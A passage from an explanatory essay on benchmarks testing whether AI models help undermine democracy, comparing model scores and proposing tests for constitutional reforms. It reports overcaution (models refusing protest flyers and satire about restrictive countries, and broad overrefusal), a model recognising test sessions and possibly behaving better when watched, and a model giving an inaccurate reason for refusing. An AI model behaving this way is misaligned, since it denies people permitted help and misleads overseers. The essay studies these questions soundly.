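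Hall has since produced a new version with 103 scenarios that developers can't see in advance and so can't train their models on. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* lists the overall scores of 20 models, copied from the leaderboard on 20 July 2026. According to this second-hand account, Claude Fable 5 resisted 91.3 per cent of the requests, GPT-5.6 Sol 85.4, Grok 4.5 66, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 11.7. These figures aren't comparable with those from March because the scenarios had changed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also all released newer models.

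The July scores are comparable with one another, though, and they suggest that developers can change the result. Grok's score rose from 25.2 per cent for version 4.20 to 66 per cent for version 4.5. A model's country of origin doesn't explain much of the variation. China's Kimi K3 resisted 90.3 per cent of the requests, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an American model, resisted none.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 models responded to 576 requests about power in general, including power in offices and markets. The models refused 3.1 per cent of requests from users who wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5 per cent from users who wanted to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6 per cent from users who wanted to take someone else's power for themselves. They refused 13.8 per cent of requests to help take power from an individual and 41.3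 per cent of requests to help take it from a whole society.

That pattern is sensible, but the models' responses depended little on how much power the user already had. Martorell and colleagues found no effect of existing power within any of the three kinds of request, and only a modest effect when they combined all three. This is a serious gap for questions about regimes, because a president who wants more control over the courts is usually more dangerous than an opposition candidate who wants the same thing. The requests also left out how the user planned to get the power. Someone who hopes to replace a government by winning an election wants to take power from the people who hold it, so a model that refuses more of these requests isn't necessarily better.

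### Anthropic's version of the test

Anthropic added a measure called "Undermining liberal democracy" to its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, and credits Hall's test as the inspiration. Anthropic defines it as willing cooperation with actions that "seriously and directly threaten the functioning of liberal democracy". Its examples are planning a coup or an *autogolpe* (when a sitting leader seizes unlawful powers), tampering with elections, and politically motivated surveillance, censorship or intimidation by a government.

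To measure this, an AI investigator plays out a scenario with Claude. It can invent the user, the standing instructions and the results of Claude's actions, and it can go back and try a different approach. Another model then scores Claude's behaviour on several dozen measures, including this one. For each version of Claude, two investigators each worked through about 1,300 scenarios covering many kinds of misconduct, for a total of about 2,600 sessions.

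Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reported that Opus 4.8 had continued to improve on this measure and that Mythos seemed to do even better. It also said that Anthropic was using the Dictatorship Eval to train its models, but the system card supports only the narrower claim that Hall's work inspired one of the measures. Anthropic says that its evaluations don't reuse the prompts or detailed scenario designs from training.

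The words "seriously and directly" cover a plan to arrest the opposition, but they may not cover a new appointments clause or a lower retirement age for judges. An advisor could get an excellent score and still draft every article of a constitution like Kazakhstan's. The setting is also a weakness, because Opus 4.8 could easily distinguish the fully simulated sessions from real ones when Anthropic asked it to, and a model may behave better than usual when a session looks like a test.

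A model could also get a perfect score by refusing to discuss politics at all. Anthropic therefore also reports "overrefusal", which means refusing requests that are not, on balance, likely to cause harm. Opus 4.8 did this less than Opus 4.7 and about as rarely as Mythos Preview. But this measure covers every subject, so it can't be used to tell whether Claude refuses to help with ordinary constitutional reforms. A better test would pair each harmful request with a legitimate one in similar words, such as a plan to use a court's backlog of cases as an excuse to replace its judges and a plan to clear that backlog.

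Newer system cards give overall results from the same kind of audit. In July 2026 Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model so far, and in September it reported that Mythos 5.1 had regressed slightly on misaligned behaviour overall. Both results combine many kinds of behaviour, from deceiving users to reckless use of tools, so neither shows how the models respond to requests to undermine democracy.

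Anthropic also observed that Opus 4.8's willingness to help with some sensitive requests could depend on which country it thought was involved. Martorell and colleagues found something similar when they tested 24 models on requests that were identical except for swapped nationalities. The models were somewhat more willing to help foreigners take power from Americans than the reverse. An advisor should sometimes treat countries differently, since an emergency law is riskier where the courts are weak, but it can't judge the courts from a person's nationality alone.

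### Should a model refuse an elected government?

Hall published the test soon after a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had drawn red lines around mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over how the US military operates.

Hall sets out both sides of the argument. Some people think models need the right values because they do a growing share of society's work and will otherwise become tools for anyone who wants to misuse them. Others see AI as a normal technology whose users should decide what to do with it. An official's request for help to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" could describe ordinary administration or a system of repression, depending on facts the model can't see. A model that refused all such requests would be useless for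 most legitimate government work. Democracies also have elections and courts to restrain officials, and on this view private companies shouldn't put themselves above both.

Hall thinks each side is partly right. He wants models to be able to recognise what they are helping to build, and democratic, regulatory and contractual rules to determine how they respond.

The complaint about private companies is strongest when voters can replace the government and courts can stop it. A ministry in such a country that wants to merge two regulators should be able to get an AI advisor's help without first having to justify the merger. The complaint is much weaker when the ministry wants to weaken the courts or prevent voters from replacing the government. Winning an election entitles a government to rule until the next one, but even majority support doesn't entitle it to cancel the next election, for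 the reasons Walzer and Christiano give.

A refusal also does not stop the government from drafting the law itself or finding a model that complies. Civil servants sometimes refuse drafting work too, but a company's rule applies in every ministry that uses its product, and the public had no part in making it. Those are good reasons for the company to publish the rule and keep it narrow.

Refusals are more likely to stop a mayor's aide than a president. Hall writes in Free Systems that the head of a leading AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's guardrails, and he calls for constraints outside the model.

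### Refusing the people who object

An advisor can also help autocrats by refusing their critics. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models on requests about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five punish some criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five rarely or never do (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Board reviews Meta's content decisions and gets its money from a trust that Meta funds. One of the models was Meta's, but Meta had no role in the study.

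The researchers asked the models for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of these requests about the restrictive countries and 14 per cent about the permissive ones. The Board estimated that the odds of refusal were about 8.6 times higher for the restrictive countries, but with only ten places in the sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 27.

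All the requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia, where people may legally criticise the king of Thailand. Gemini 3 Pro still declined to write anything that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which punish insults to royalty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but refused all five against Xi Jinping. In one refusal, it wrote that it couldn't criticise any political leader in this way. The Board warns that a model's stated reason isn't a reliable guide to why it refused.

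The study can't identify the cause, which could be the training text, later safety training, company policy or a mixture of these. Restrictive laws can't be the whole explanation, because Taiwan protects free speech and still had the fifth-highest refusal rate. The researchers tested the underlying models with the cloud providers' safety filters off, so people using the public apps may get different results.

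Concern for the user's safety is a better reason than respect for the king. The Board also asked whether there were good reasons to join a protest. Models said no 232 times about the restrictive countries, and they mentioned risk in their reasoning in 57 per cent of those cases, compared with 12 per cent for the permissive countries. A protester in Brisbane hardly faces that risk. Someone in Bangkok could go to prison over a flyer, and an advisor should say so, but that person can then decide whether to take the risk.

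Most of the models that refused some of these requests refused the flyer more often than the limerick, perhaps because a flyer can bring people onto the street. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined this difference in ten models by changing one feature of a request at a time. Chinese-developed models were more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express opinions, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found the same pattern in China's censorship, which tolerates much criticism but suppresses posts that could help people act together.

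*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports that models with safety training routinely refuse to help people get round rules, even if the authority behind the rules is illegitimate or the rules themselves are deeply unjust or absurd. An advisor that looks only at legality could therefore favour whoever is already in charge. It would help an official draft a law against unauthorised protests, because that is ordinary legal work, but refuse to help a citizen hold such a protest, because that would break the law.

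### Tests for a proposed reform

Labels are unreliable, users can lie about their purpose, and legality depends on who wrote the law. The advisor does better to look at what the reform would do, and four questions cover most of it:

- Could voters still remove the people in power, in an election those people might lose?
- Can opponents, courts and journalists examine the reform before it passes and challenge it afterwards?
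- Could a later majority undo it?
- Does it give the people now in office an advantage they would otherwise lack?

The question about undoing a reform needs some care, because countries deliberately make bills of rights hard to change. The worry is a rule that protects current rulers from later voters. The US Constitution has a useful model for dealing with personal advantage. Members of Congress may vote to raise their own pay, but the raise can't take effect until after the next House election.

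A reform that Zimbabwe's National Assembly approved in June 2026 is an easy case. International IDEA reports that it would lengthen presidential and parliamentary terms from five years to seven and let parliament choose the president instead of voters. Neither change is undemocratic in itself. France had seven-year presidential terms until 2000, and South Africa's parliament elects its president. But this reform would also keep President Emmerson Mnangagwa in office until 2030, two years beyond the term voters elected him to. A later parliament could restore the old rules but couldn't undo the two extra years. An advisor could draft seven-year terms that start after the next election but should decline to help extend current terms.

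An advisor asked to help with a reform like Cameroon's should ask questions. The reform creates a vice-president whom the president appoints and can dismiss, and who would finish the term if the president died. President Paul Biya is 93 and began a seven-year term in 2025, so an unelected successor could govern for years. Under the old rules, the president of the senate would have stepped in until an early election. American vice-presidents also finish a dead president's term, but they have normally run on the same ticket. The advisor could suggest a joint ticket or an early election, and see whether the government objects.

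Hungary is a hard case for the tests. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's TISZA party ended Viktor Orbán's 16 years in power, and in June the new parliament limited prime ministers to a total of eight years. The limit makes rulers easier to remove, and it will bind Magyar too. TISZA had promised it during the campaign, so voters had a chance to examine the idea. But Orbán has served 20 years, counting an earlier term, so the limit also bars the new government's best-known opponent, whom many Hungarians might want to choose again. Undoing it would take a two-thirds majority in parliament, which Orbán's party would have to win under another leader.

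An advisor can check its bias by changing the names. If Orbán had passed a term limit in 2011 that happened to exclude only his strongest rival, most democrats would have called it an abuse. The proposed Hungarian limit holds up fairly well under this test, because eight years is a common maximum and the rule applies to everyone. The advisor should draft it, but it should also tell the government that counting past years affects one man in particular, and offer a version that counts only future years. The two-term limit that the United States adopted for its presidents in 1951 was gentler, because it exempted Harry Truman, who was then in office.

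Suppose Magyar's government next asked for a law to remove the constitutional judges whom Orbán's parliament had elected. Like the reform that Grok designed, this law would let a new majority clear out a court that can overrule it. But if the court protects the old ruling party, leaving it alone would also weaken democracy. Because the present situation may be part of the problem, comparing the law with it isn't enough. The advisor could ask whether the new court would be able to rule against the new government. If Magyar's party could choose all the replacements alone, the advisor should decline. The advisor could help with a law that had an independent panel review each judge and required some opposition votes for every new appointment.
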